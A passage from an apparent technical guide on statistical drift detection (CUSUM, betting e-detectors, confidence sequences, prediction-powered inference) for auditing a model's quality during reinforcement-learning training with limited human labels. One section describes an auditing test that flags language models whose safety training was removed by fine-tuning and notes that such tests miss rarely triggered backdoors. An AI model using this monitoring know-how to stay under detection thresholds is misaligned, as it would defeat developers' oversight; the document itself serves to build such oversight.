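This is the Shiryaev–Roberts update with bets in place of likelihood ratios. A CUSUM version tracks only the bet with the most wealth, using the update M_t = max(1, M_{t−1}) × B_t. Losses from a long period without drift no longer matter, because the bet that started when the drift began did not incur them.

Both versions are e-detectors. While the model is healthy, each dollar has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected total at any stopping time is at most the expected number of dollars paid in. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 1/α, the total at that moment is at least 1/α. Hence

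average run length ≥ expected total at the alarm ≥ 1/α

The proof doesn't require normal scores, or even independent ones.

In a run of known length, the auditor can also limit the probability of a false alarm. The auditor gives the bettor 1/40 of a dollar at each of the 40 checkpoints and raises the alarm when the bettor's total wealth reaches $20. The stakes add up to one dollar, so by Ville's inequality the probability of a false alarm in a healthy run is at most 5%. If the bettor instead receives a whole dollar at each checkpoint, the equivalent threshold is $800. Shin and colleagues note that monitoring with no planned end can offer a similar guarantee if the stakes shrink over time, but then later changes take longer to detect. With 40 equal stakes, the delay is about the same wherever the onset falls.

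After a drop to 0.50, the bet that starts at the onset has to grow 800-fold. With the margin for checkpoint noise, its log wealth grows by 0.017 per label, so the required increase of log 800 ≈ 6.7 takes about 390 labels, or four checkpoints.

Shin and colleagues tested their method on eight seasons of wins and losses by the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. The data resemble a series of audits because a team's chance of winning changes from game to game. They assumed only that this chance was at most 0.49 before the change and at least 0.51 after it, and divided the money among 69 stakes. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, when LeBron James returned to the team. On the points margin in each game, the version that adds up all the bets raised an alarm in March 2015, while the CUSUM version, with the same threshold,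 raised one in February 2016. The sum is never smaller than its largest term, which the CUSUM version uses, so the sum never reaches the threshold later.

They also ran a simulation in which the mean of win/loss data rose from 0.5 to 0.6, with a target run length of 500 labels and 5,000 repetitions. A CUSUM given both rates and an exact threshold had a worst average delay of 91.3 labels. A generalised likelihood-ratio method, which estimates the new rate as it goes, had a delay of 123.7 labels. Both e-detectors were given only that the new rate was between 0.51 and 0.99, and their delays fell between those two. The e-detector that adds up the bets used the threshold from the proof, without tuning by simulation.

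*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) proves that betting achieves the shortest possible delay as the run length grows, if the money is spread over an infinite list of stakes. That delay approaches the logarithm of the run length divided by the information per label. The information is at least 2Δ², which is again 0.02 for a shortfall of 0.1. Not knowing the size of the fall therefore adds little to the delay when run lengths are very long, but a 40-checkpoint run is far from that limit.

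### Repeated confidence sequences

E-detectors need an acceptable win rate q. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, describe a method that can work without one. It starts a new confidence sequence at each step and keeps updating all the earlier ones. While the win rate stays constant, all the intervals should contain it, so the method raises an alarm when no single value lies in all of them.

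If each sequence has an error probability of α, the average run length is at least 1/α. The method generalises Lorden's 1971 idea of starting a new test at every observation and stopping when any of them rejects the null hypothesis. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) used an earlier version, which compared a single forward sequence with others that ran backwards from the latest observation. The newer method doesn't need independent observations, which running time backwards normally requires, and its guaranteed average run length is about twice as long.

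The detection delay depends on how quickly the intervals narrow. In the running example, starting a new sequence at each checkpoint with α = 1/800 keeps the false-alarm risk over 40 checkpoints below 5%. By the half-width formula above, and ignoring checkpoint noise, a sequence that starts when the rate drops to 0.50 excludes 0.60 after about 480 labels, or five checkpoints. If the auditor doesn't know the healthy rate, the new sequence's interval must also stop overlapping the interval from the sequence that began at checkpoint 1. After 20 healthy checkpoints, that older interval still extends 0.046 on either side of its estimate, so detection takes about 1,450 labels, or 15 checkpoints.

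Without a known baseline, the method also raises an alarm when the model improves. In a training run, the auditor would have to restrict it to detecting declines, for example by checking only whether a new interval lies entirely below an older one.

### Harmful and benign shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their test to ignore changes in a model's data or behaviour that barely affect its performance. The null hypothesis is that the error rate on new data is no more than the original error rate plus a tolerance. A fixed sample of original data gives an upper bound on the original error rate, and a confidence sequence gives a lower bound on the new one. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. Each bound uses half the allowed false-alarm probability, so the guarantee accounts for uncertainty in the original error rate.

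The main simulation used a tolerance of 0.05 and a baseline sample of 1,000 examples, which put the upper bound about 0.025 above the estimate. Each run then tested 40 batches of 50 examples with a changed mix of two classes, and each setting was repeated 250 times. Betting bounds detected harmful changes most often and with the fewest examples. In a second simulation, the mix changed gradually, by ten percentage points every 200 examples. Betting bounds were no longer valid, but a test based on the running average consistently detected the harm.

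They also tested a classifier of handwritten digits on distorted images, allowing its error rate to rise by 10%. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently trigger an alarm, but shifting their position did, although people would probably find that change the least disruptive. With a different classifier and photographs covered in artificial fog, only the heaviest of three fog levels was consistently harmful. A test that detects any change in the images could not have separated the harmful changes from the others.

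The tolerance has a high price when labels are scarce. In the running example, the same allowances would lower the effective limit from 0.60 to

0.60 − 0.05 − 0.025 = 0.525

A model that has fallen to 0.50 is only 0.025 below this limit. Even a bet that started at the onset would need almost 3,000 labels, or about 30 checkpoints, to confirm the fall. Confirming a fall to 0.45 would take about 330 labels. A tolerance of 0.05 therefore makes sense only if the developer can accept falls of nearly 0.10.

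The running-average version also dilutes late drift. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention Lorden's repeated tests as a way to turn their method into a change detector.

### Testing for any change in a language model's behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied betting to language models directly. Their test gives each prompt to a baseline model and to the current model, and an automatic scorer rates both outputs between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ learns from past batches to tell the two models' scores apart. For scores b and b′, the multiplier is

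(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

where ε is the tolerance. The network updates only after each bet, so it never sees the scores it is betting on.

Fine-tuning removed the safety training from versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, producing ten checkpoints of each with known changes. With up to 2,000 outputs and a 5% error limit, the test detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer outputs to detect more heavily altered checkpoints. When the two models were the same, false positives stayed below 4%.

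The tolerance was based on how much harmless changes affect the scores. For toxicity, the smallest tolerance was 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test detected all five versions of Llama 3 fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, but it detected fewer at larger tolerances. For translation, the tolerance was the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt, which raised the average quality score from 0.168 to 0.177. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from Aya 23, a multilingual model with an average of 0.297, in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 outputs.

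Aya 23 is the better translator, so the last result also shows a drawback for monitoring training. The test detects a change in either direction, and a healthy run is supposed to change the model. An auditor who wants an alarm only for deterioration should use a one-sided bet on the gold label. The behavioural test is more useful for a property that training should not change and that is easy to score automatically, such as toxicity. Richter and colleagues add that the test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which rarely appear in ordinary outputs.

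The network also has to learn during the test. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) instead trains a classifier on historical data before monitoring begins. This requires fewer new labels, but it needs examples of the kinds of deterioration the auditor expects, perhaps from earlier runs that went wrong.

### Betting or CUSUM?

For win/loss labels, the CUSUM e-detector with the best stake is an ordinary CUSUM on the individual labels. The exact best stake against a fall in win rate from 0.60 to 0.50 is 0.1/0.24 ≈ 0.417, which multiplies the wealth by 1.25 after a loss and 0.83 after a win. These factors are the likelihood ratios 0.50/0.40 and 0.50/0.60. The two methods differ in their thresholds. The e-detector's threshold comes from a proof that covers every healthy distribution, while the usual CUSUM threshold is calculated for one distribution.

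When the assumed distribution is correct, the general proof sets a higher threshold than necessary. The normal-theory chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5, a log-likelihood-ratio threshold of 5, has an average run length of 931. To guarantee the same run length, the general proof requires a threshold of log 931 ≈ 6.8. After a fall of one standard deviation, the log-likelihood ratio grows by an average of 0.5 per audit, so the higher threshold adds nearly four audits to a delay of about ten. Summing the bets instead of keeping the largest removes about half of the added delay.

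The difference nearly disappears for larger drops. The table shows typical delays for a drop from 0.60 to 0.50 after 20 healthy checkpoints, with a false-alarm risk of about 5% or less over the run. These delays don't account for checkpoint noise.

| Method | Audits until the alarm | Needs a known healthy rate |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, k = 0.5 and h = 5 | 4 | Yes |
| E-detector, λ = 0.4 | 4 | Yes |
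| Repeated confidence sequences | 5 | Yes |
| Confidence sequence for the running average | 9 | Yes |
| Repeated confidence sequences, unknown baseline | 15 | No |
| Single bet, λ = 0.4 | 20 | Yes |

If the win rate instead falls by 0.01 per checkpoint, an e-detector with λ = 0.2 takes about 11 checkpoints, compared with about nine for the CUSUM.

Wang and Xie (2022) argue in *Sequential change-point detection* that distribution-free methods are unnecessary, and may perform worse, when the auditor can describe the data reasonably well. A win/loss label has only two values, so its distribution is easy to describe. The case for betting is stronger when graders give scores on a scale, because those scores can bunch at a few values or change their spread during training. Betting only requires the auditor to rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1.

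Anytime validity protects against repeated looks, but not against a wrong baseline. If the true healthy rate is 0.576 and the auditor sets q to 0.60, the bettor has an advantage from the first label even without drift, and the guarantee fails. The same error greatly shortens the CUSUM's run length. The unknown-baseline version of repeated confidence sequences and the two-bound test of Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this problem by accounting for uncertainty in the baseline, which makes both much slower to detect drift.

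For 100 win/loss labels per checkpoint and a well-measured baseline, CUSUM is the better routine alarm because it is slightly faster on gradual drift and easy to calibrate. An e-detector is better when the size of each audit depends on earlier results. After a worrying audit, the auditor can request 200 labels at the next checkpoint instead of 100 and keep the 5% limit, as long as the margin for checkpoint noise allows for the larger number. The CUSUM tables apply only when the standard deviation is the same at every audit, so after changing the audit size the auditor would have to rescale the scores and check the false-alarm rate by simulation.

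## How many labels per checkpoint a given drift rate requires

CUSUM and related methods raise an alarm when the evidence of a decline reaches the threshold b. An auditor can estimate the detection delay by working out how much evidence each audit adds after the decline begins, and then how many audits it takes to reach b.

Suppose that the true win rate at some checkpoint is s below its healthy level, and that the detector is looking for a fall of exactly that size. An audit of n labels then adds on average

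n s² / (2σ²)

to the log-likelihood ratio, which is n times the growth per label in the betting test.

### Step, slope and curve

If the win rate drops by δ all at once and stays there, every audit adds the same amount, and the evidence reaches b after about

τ ≈ 2bσ² / (nδ²)

checkpoints. This is the classical result that Xie and colleagues describe.

In a steady decline the shortfall is c at the first affected checkpoint, 2c at the second and 3c at the third. The squares 1 + 4 + 9 + ... + τ² add up to about τ³/3, so the evidence after τ checkpoints is about nc²τ³/(6σ²). Setting this equal to b gives

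τ ≈ (6bσ² / (nc²))^(1/3)

Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, derived a version of this formula for banks of sensors on machines that slowly wear out. With a single sensor it reduces to the one above. In the running example, with b = ln 200 ≈ 5.3, a drift of 0.01 per checkpoint and 100 labels, it gives

τ ≈ (6 × 5.3 × 0.25 / (100 × 0.0001))^(1/3) ≈ 795^(1/3) ≈ 9.3 checkpoints

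The alarm comes about 460 training steps after the onset, when the win rate has fallen by 0.09. Because the delay τ shrinks only with the cube root of n, the number of labels per checkpoint, halving it takes 800 labels per checkpoint instead of 100. The loss at the alarm is the drift rate c times τ, so the same increase in labels also halves the loss.

Just past a smooth peak the decline is slower still at first. The shortfall grows roughly with the square of the time since the peak, as a, 4a, 9a and so on, and the same calculation gives

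τ ≈ (10bσ² / (na²))^(1/5)

With a = 0.001, the win rate falls by 0.10 after ten checkpoints, as it does on the straight line. The delay is 10.6 checkpoints, but halving it would now take 32 times as many labels, or 3,200 per checkpoint.

### Why the roots differ

*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) gives a general rule that covers all three cases. Its growth function g(τ) is the expected evidence after τ measurements. When the threshold b is large, the shortest achievable delay is approximately the τ at which g(τ) = b.

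| Shortfall at the i-th checkpoint | Evidence after τ checkpoints | Labels needed to halve the delay |
|---|---|---|
| δ | nδ²τ / (2σ²) | 2 times |
| c × i | nc²τ³ / (6σ²) | 8 times |
| a × i² | na²τ⁵ / (10σ²) | 32 times |

Extra labels do little to make the alarm sound earlier when most of the evidence arrives late in the delay between the start of the drift and the alarm. The first half of that delay provides half of the evidence if the drift is a sudden step, an eighth if it is a linear decline, and about a thirtieth if it is a quadratic decline.

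Liang and colleagues were interested in epidemics, where infections grow exponentially at first. If a model's shortfall doubled at every checkpoint, eight times the labels would bring the alarm forward by only about one and a half checkpoints, regardless of the original delay, though a decline like that quickly becomes obvious anyway.

If a shortfall of 0.05 fades in proportion to 1/√i, the evidence for it grows only logarithmically, and with 100 labels per checkpoint it would take more than 20,000 checkpoints to reach the threshold b. A shortfall that fades this way can therefore go undetected, which is usually acceptable when the aim is to find lasting harm.

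### How far to trust the formulas

These are large-threshold approximations for a detector matched to the drift, which is given the shape and speed of the decline and only has to find its onset. Cao and colleagues also tested a detector that estimates the slopes. In one simulation, 10 of 100 sensors drifted, and they set the threshold to give one false alarm every 5,000 measurements on average. The delay fell from 54.2 measurements at a slope of 0.01 to 12.7 at 0.09, a ratio of 4.27. The cube-root formula predicts a ratio of 9^(2/3) ≈ 4.33.

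A detector designed for an abrupt shift was nearly as fast on their slopes as one designed for a growing decline, but much worse at estimating when the change began. So an auditor who uses an ordinary CUSUM can still plan with the cube-root formula. A detector designed for a growing decline can move its best-fitting onset back in time, which a CUSUM never does. Liang and colleagues give an example in which one extreme measurement shifts the onset from the second observation to the first. A very bad audit result can therefore make the decline appear to have started earlier than previously estimated.

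The formulas give a typical delay, but the actual delay varies by chance. For the drift of 0.01, the standard deviation of the delay is roughly two checkpoints. For a step of 0.05, which has a similar typical delay of 10.6 checkpoints, the standard deviation is more than six, because the evidence is still rising slowly when it nears the threshold.

The threshold b = ln 200 guarantees an average run length of at least 200 checkpoints, by the same argument as for e-detectors. Guaranteeing a false-alarm risk of at most 5% over 40 checkpoints requires b = ln 800 ≈ 6.7. For the linear drift, this stricter threshold lengthens the delay only from 9.3 to 10.0 checkpoints, because the cube root also reduces the effect of b. For the step of 0.05, it adds almost three checkpoints.

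### Two ways to hide a slope

Cao and colleagues advise against charting the change from each audit to the next. Doing so turns the slope into a step with a constant average change of −c, which looks like the textbook case, but subtracting one measurement from another doubles the variance. When they tried it on simulated data from aircraft engines, a visible trend almost disappeared. In the running example, a CUSUM that treated the differences as independent would gain only 0.01 units of evidence per checkpoint and take about 530 checkpoints to reach b.

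A moving baseline causes a similar problem. Browne (2022), in *A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change*, notes that a detector which keeps re-estimating normal behaviour can treat the early part of a gradual change as normal, and then detect the change late or never. Suppose the auditor compares each audit with the average of the previous ten. Under a steady decline of c per checkpoint, that average falls too, and the apparent shortfall stops growing at 5.5c. This increases the detection delay from about 9 checkpoints to about 15 for a drift of 0.01, and from about 21 to more than 100, well beyond the end of the run, for a drift of 0.003. The baseline should therefore stay fixed unless the auditor has a specific reason to change it.

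### Delays for several drift rates

The table uses the cube-root formula with b = ln 200 and accounts only for label noise. Its last two columns show how many labels graders produce between the onset of drift and the alarm, and how far the win rate has fallen by the time of the alarm.

| Drift per checkpoint | Labels per checkpoint | Delay in checkpoints | Delay in training steps | Labels during the delay | Win rate lost |
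|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 50 | 18.5 | 930 | 930 | 0.09 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 14.7 | 740 | 1,470 | 0.07 |
| 0.005 | 400 | 9.3 | 460 | 3,700 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 11.7 | 580 | 580 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.3 | 460 | 930 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 5.8 | 290 | 2,330 | 0.06 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 7.4 | 370 | 370 | 0.15 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 5.8 | 290 | 580 | 0.12 |
| 0.02 | 400 | 3.7 | 180 | 1,470 | 0.07 |

Over all 40 checkpoints, the three audit sizes cost 2,000, 4,000 and 16,000 labels, whether or not any drift occurs.

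Faster drift triggers an earlier alarm but does more damage before it. The quality lost by the time of the alarm grows with the cube root of the drift rate, so a decline eight times as fast doubles the loss. The auditor rarely knows the drift rate c in advance, but misjudging it by a factor of two changes the expected loss by only about a quarter.

If the developer can say how large a loss L is tolerable, the formula gives the audit size directly:

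n ≈ 6bσ²c / L³

A drift of 0.01 and a tolerable loss of 0.05 require about 640 labels per checkpoint. Raising the tolerable loss to 0.10 reduces this to about 80.

### When more labels stop helping

The calculation so far leaves out the variation between healthy checkpoints, which has a standard deviation ω of 0.02 in the running example. Replacing σ²/n with σ²/n + ω² gives

τ ≈ (6b(σ²/n + ω²) / c²)^(1/3)

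However large n becomes, the delay can't fall below (6bω²/c²)^(1/3). For a drift of 0.01 per checkpoint, that limit is 5.0 checkpoints.

| Labels per checkpoint | Delay with label noise only | Delay with ω = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14.7 | 14.9 |
| 100 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| 400 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| 800 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| 1,600 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 6,400 | 2.3 | 5.2 |

At 100 labels, checkpoint noise adds less than half a checkpoint to the delay. But with this noise, multiplying the labels by eight shortens the delay by little more than a third instead of a half, and going from 800 labels to 6,400 shortens it by less than one checkpoint.

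To get an alarm within six checkpoints, the auditor needs about 370 labels per checkpoint if ω is zero and about 900 if it is 0.02. An alarm within five checkpoints needs 640 labels per checkpoint if ω is zero, but if ω is 0.02 it is just out of reach, however many labels the auditor buys. So it's worth estimating ω before paying for very large audits.

The lower limit on the delay rises if neighbouring checkpoints fluctuate together. *Efficient Sampling Plans for Control Charts When Monitoring an Autocorrelated Process* (2006), a Virginia Tech dissertation, studies sampling plans for such processes, where each value depends partly on the previous one and measurement adds its own error. If fluctuations in the win rate had a correlation of 0.5 between adjacent checkpoints, and this halved with each further checkpoint, they would affect a long average as much as independent fluctuations with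 three times the variance. The lower limit would then be about seven checkpoints.

### Many small audits or a few large ones

A developer who can label an average of two outputs per training step could label 20 every 10 steps, 100 every 50, or 400 every 200. If drift is linear, this choice hardly affects the detection delay.

To see why, let r be the number of labels per training step, m the drift per step and H the number of steps between checkpoints. Then n = rH and c = mH. Substituting these into the cube-root formula and multiplying by H to convert checkpoints into steps gives

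delay in steps ≈ (6bσ² / (rm²))^(1/3)

and H has cancelled out. Wider spacing means fewer audits, but each has more labels and sees a larger fall.

Rounding changes this slightly because an alarm can only come at an audit, and drift can begin between them. Averaged over when the drift begins, the expected evidence reaches b = ln 200 after 463 steps with audits every 10 steps, 464 with audits every 50, and 470 with audits every 200.

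The threshold matters a little more. An average run length of 200 checkpoints means 2,000 steps if checkpoints are 10 steps apart and 40,000 if they are 200 apart. If the auditor uses the guarantee from Liang and colleagues to ensure an average run length of 10,000 steps at every spacing, b has to be 6.9 for 10-step spacing and 3.9 for 200-step spacing, and the delays become about 510 and 430 steps. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of rare audits, because the guarantee is more conservative when each audit adds only a little evidence. Calibrating the thresholds by simulation would remove much of the difference.

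Checkpoint noise favours frequent audits. If the fluctuations are independent, with ω = 0.02 at every spacing, the delay is 468 steps for audits every 10 steps, 487 for every 50 and 546 for every 200. But models ten steps apart probably share most of their fluctuations, so the gain from very close spacing would be smaller.

Quality engineers have studied the same choice for decades. *On the Most Economical Sample Size for Controlling the Mean of a Population* (Weiler, 1952) derives a simple formula for the sample size that detects a given change with the least inspection. *Control Charts and the Efficient Allocation of Sampling Resources* (Reynolds and Stoumbos, 2004) compares single measurements with larger samples at the same number of measurements per hour, for lasting shifts, brief shifts and steady drifts. Single measurements on a CUSUM or EWMA chart performed best overall. The Shewhart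 chart did better with larger samples, but even then it was worse than the CUSUM and EWMA charts on almost everything except simplicity.

A Shewhart chart uses only the current sample, so it can combine more evidence only if that sample is larger. A CUSUM accumulates evidence across samples, so grouping the measurements first only delays the next chance to raise an alarm. JMP's *Example of CUSUM Chart with Subgroups* quotes Montgomery's standard textbook as saying that CUSUM samples larger than one need a justification, such as an economy of scale.

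Larger audits of language models cost less per label, because the costs of generating outputs, briefing the graders and checking their consistency depend little on the number of labels. The detection delay in training steps is nearly the same across a wide range of audit spacings, so a developer can choose the spacing mainly by cost. But audits should be close enough together that a sudden collapse couldn't go unnoticed for long.

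In a companion paper, Reynolds and Stoumbos consider spreading each sample over the interval instead of taking it all at the end. Reinforcement learning makes this easy because the model produces new outputs at every step. The auditor could grade two outputs from each of the last 50 steps instead of 100 from the checkpoint. This would average over short-lived fluctuations, but the graded outputs would be about 25 steps old on average. They would also have to answer audit prompts, not training prompts.

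### Spending labels where they matter

A fixed audit schedule uses as many labels early in a healthy run as in the middle of a decline. Schemes that adapt to the results can use fewer labels in the healthy run and more in the decline. *X̄ Charts with Variable Sampling Intervals* (Reynolds, Amin and colleagues, 1988) proposed sampling again soon when the last sample hints at a change, and waiting longer when it doesn't.

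*Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2011) describes a detector with two thresholds. After each time step, the detector calculates the probability that the change has happened. It raises an alarm if the probability is above the upper threshold and skips the next measurement if it is below the lower one. The probability rises during skipped steps because the change could have happened then, and the detector resumes measuring once the probability passes the lower threshold.

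In simulations with an abrupt shift of one standard deviation, this rule used 25% fewer measurements before the change with about the same delay, and up to 70% fewer with a 10% longer delay. Measuring even less often lengthened the delay much more. With a shift of 0.75 standard deviations and measurements at only 7.5% of the time steps before the change, the average delay was 30, compared with about 13 from their formula for a detector that measures at every step.

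The probability calculation requires a prior, an assumption about how likely a change is at each step, and few developers have enough past runs to estimate one. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) removes this requirement by modifying CUSUM so that the statistic can go below zero. When it does, the auditor skips audits and adds a fixed amount μ for each one skipped, until the statistic is back at zero. Stronger evidence against drift pushes the statistic further below zero, so the auditor skips more audits.

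The invented series of twelve audits from the section on control charts illustrates this, with the same allowance of 0.5 and threshold of 4, and with μ = 0.5. The first score of 0.63 takes the statistic to −1.06, so the auditor skips the next three audits. The fifth score takes it to −0.69, so the auditor skips two more. From the eighth audit onwards the statistic stays positive, and it raises the alarm at the twelfth, when it reaches 4.36. The ordinary CUSUM raised its alarm at the same audit but used 1,200 labels, compared with 700 for the modified one.

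Skipping measurements never makes false alarms more frequent, because the modified statistic never exceeds the ordinary CUSUM from the full series. In simulations with a shift of 0.75 standard deviations, using half of the measurements in the long run delayed detection slightly, and using a quarter delayed it by about six time steps. Skipping the same share of measurements at random did considerably worse.

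The size of a future decline is usually unknown. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control* (Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee, 2024) designs its detection rule for the hardest change to detect among those that matter, which for an audit would be the smallest harmful decline. The delay guarantee then covers larger declines too. On public health data from the start of a pandemic, the rule was nearly as fast as a test that used every observation.

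These simulated results are all for abrupt changes. Adaptive schemes should work at least as well for gradual drift, because audits just after the onset provide so little evidence that skipping some of them loses little. Unlike a factory, which cannot recover a skipped measurement, a developer can generate outputs from a saved checkpoint later. The auditor can therefore skip a checkpoint and go back to grade it if the next audit looks bad. Because the number of labels then depends on earlier results, the auditor should use an e-detector.

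### Waiting for the graders

The delay formulas assume that labels arrive immediately. If graders need a day to return an audit and the model trains for 200 steps a day, each result is four checkpoints out of date when it arrives. In the running example, the developer then learns of the decline 13.3 checkpoints after the onset instead of 9.3, and the win rate has fallen by 0.13 instead of 0.09.

Grading faster can be cheaper than collecting more labels. Shortening the turnaround by one checkpoint has the same effect as raising the audit size from 100 labels per checkpoint to about 140. At 400 labels, it has the same effect as adding about 300 more, even before allowing for checkpoint noise.

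Turnaround time also limits adaptive schemes, because the auditor has to decide on the next audit before getting the results of the last one. If the developer keeps every checkpoint, the auditor can defer the decision, but this adds to the delay.

The developer could instead pause training at each checkpoint until the labels arrive. With a one-day turnaround, a 2,000-step run would then spend 40 days waiting and 10 days training. Continuing to train while waiting wastes far less computing time, since the developer discards at most one extra day of training after a real alarm. Pausing every time makes sense only when grading is quick, when other work can use the hardware during the pause, or when continuing could cause harm that returning to an earlier checkpoint wouldn't undo, such as when people are already using the latest model.

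As a compromise, the developer can pause training only after a warning. On a CUSUM chart with an allowance of 0.5, a healthy model first passes a warning level of 2 after about 39 audits on average, so a typical healthy run would pause about once. With a drift of 0.01, the CUSUM statistic reaches 2 6.7 checkpoints after the onset, and the developer learns of this four checkpoints later. Training then stops while the graders finish the outstanding audits, which typically contain enough evidence for a full alarm. The model has then trained for about 11 checkpoints past the onset instead of 13.

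### From delay to further optimization

The effect of a detection delay depends on when in training it starts. If KL distance grows with the square of the number of steps, as it did without a KL penalty in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a nine-checkpoint delay multiplies KL distance by 3.6 when drift starts at checkpoint 10 and by 2.1 when it starts at checkpoint 20. KL distance usually grows more slowly with a penalty, and the developer can read the figure from the training log.

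The illustrative humped curve from the first section allows a fuller calculation. Its gold score peaks at a KL distance of 55 nats. Suppose that the win rate at the peak is 0.60 and that a fall of 0.1 standard deviations in gold score lowers it by 0.024, which is the Bradley–Terry rate if one standard deviation equals one point. The detector knows the shape of the curve, and label noise is the only noise. Adding up the evidence checkpoint by checkpoint until it reaches ln 200 gives these results:

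| Labels per checkpoint | Grading time in training steps | Checkpoints past the peak | KL distance (nats) | Gold score lost (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 14 | 207 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 200 | 18 | 269 | 0.61 |
| 800 | 0 | 9 | 141 | 0.17 |
| 800 | 200 | 13 | 193 | 0.34 |

Even with instant grading and 100 labels per checkpoint, the KL distance nearly quadruples over the 14 checkpoints before the alarm. The first seven checkpoints supply only 5% of the evidence needed. Graders who take 200 steps to return 800 labels do little better than graders who return 100 immediately, although they cost eight times as much.

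## Using cheap scores to stretch human labels

The proxy's scores can't reveal drift on their own, but they can make each human label more informative. The auditor scores a large sample of outputs with the proxy, which is cheap enough to run on every output, and uses the gold labels to measure how wrong the proxy is. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

### Correcting an average

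Suppose that graders label 100 outputs from a checkpoint, and the proxy judges those 100 and another 1,500. The corrected win rate is

proxy win rate on the 1,500 + (gold win rate on the 100 − proxy win rate on the 100)

If the proxy picks the model's answer in 70% of the 1,500 comparisons and in 72 of the 100, and the graders pick it in 61 of the 100, the estimate is 0.70 + 0.61 − 0.72 = 0.59. A proxy that overstates the win rate by ten points everywhere does not bias the estimate, because the error cancels. The number of human labels saved depends on whether the proxy and the graders tend to pick the same winners.

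The auditor can also multiply both proxy terms by a weight, and so rely less on a poor proxy. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and gold verdicts, and N the number of outputs that only the proxy judges. If both kinds of verdict vary equally, the best weight is ρ/(1 + n/N), and the variance of the estimate is

(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ²N/(n + N))

The table shows how many ordinary labels the 100 labels are then equivalent to. The last column gives the detection delay for a drift of 0.01 per checkpoint, from the cube-root formula without checkpoint noise.

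| Correlation ρ | Worth of 100 labels, best weight | Worth of 100 labels, weight of 1 | Delay in checkpoints, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 416 | 375 | 5.8 |
| 0.7 | 185 | 150 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 131 | 94 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 109 | 68 | 9.0 |
| 0 | 100 | 48 | 9.3 |

A correlation of 0.7 between proxy scores and human labels nearly doubles the value of the labels, but the alarm comes less than two checkpoints earlier. If the proxy has a weight of 1, using it is worse than using no proxy when the correlation is below about 0.53.

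### A bet on every output

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, apply the same correction to betting tests. Let e(y) be the amount by which an ordinary bet multiplies the wealth when the gold label is y, and let m be the proxy's prediction of that label. For each output, the auditor asks for a gold label with probability π. The wealth is then multiplied by

- e(m), if there is no label
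- e(m) + (e(y) − e(m))/π, if there is one

Averaging over the random choice of whether to label gives

(1 − π) × e(m) + π × [e(m) + (e(y) − e(m))/π]
= e(m) + e(y) − e(m) = e(y)

The prediction m cancels out, so the bet has the same average payoff as a bet on the gold label, however bad the proxy is. The limit on false alarms therefore still holds.

Labeling fewer outputs requires a smaller stake. With a stake of 0.4, the earlier bet multiplies the wealth by 0.84 after a win and 1.24 after a loss. If graders label a tenth of the outputs and record a win where the proxy predicted a loss, the multiplier is 1.24 − 0.40/0.1 = −2.76. Negative wealth would break the guarantee, so Csillag and colleagues require the labeling probability π to be at least 1 − a/b, where a and b are the smallest and largest multipliers of the ordinary bet. A stake of 0.4 therefore needs labels for at least 32% of outputs,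 and labeling only 10% means cutting the stake to about 0.1.

Smaller bets can still need fewer labels when they draw on ten times as many outputs. Suppose the proxy judges 1,000 outputs per checkpoint, graders label 100 of them, and the two disagree on 15%, with errors equally common in both directions. After a drop to 0.50, a single bet with a stake of 0.05 typically needs about 110 labels to reach a wealth of 20, compared with 150 for labels alone.

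Csillag and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts forest cover type. In one experiment, they gradually corrupted the data and allowed labels for about 0.5% of cases. The prediction-powered test detected the rising error rate far sooner than a test that used only the labelled cases. A third test treated the predictions as labels, without correction, and raised an alarm before the error rate had passed the limit.

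Their change-point study used the same model with an abrupt change in its error rate. It applied the repeated confidence sequences of Shekhar and Ramdas to prediction-powered bets. This method located the change accurately, while the same procedure using only the labelled cases found no change. The study reports only one series, so it doesn't give a typical detection delay. The predictor also learned from each new label, whereas a reward model usually stays fixed during a run.

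### Savings in risk monitoring

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured detection delays directly in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They used predictions to tighten both bounds in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful shifts. Each time step had one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones, and the false-alarm limit was high, at 25%.

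In the main language-model experiment, a small Qwen model answered questions that became harder from step 200, and its average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The test using labels alone raised the alarm at about step 530, and the prediction-powered version did so at about step 500, a 12% shorter delay. In an image experiment, the delay fell from about 200 steps to 160.

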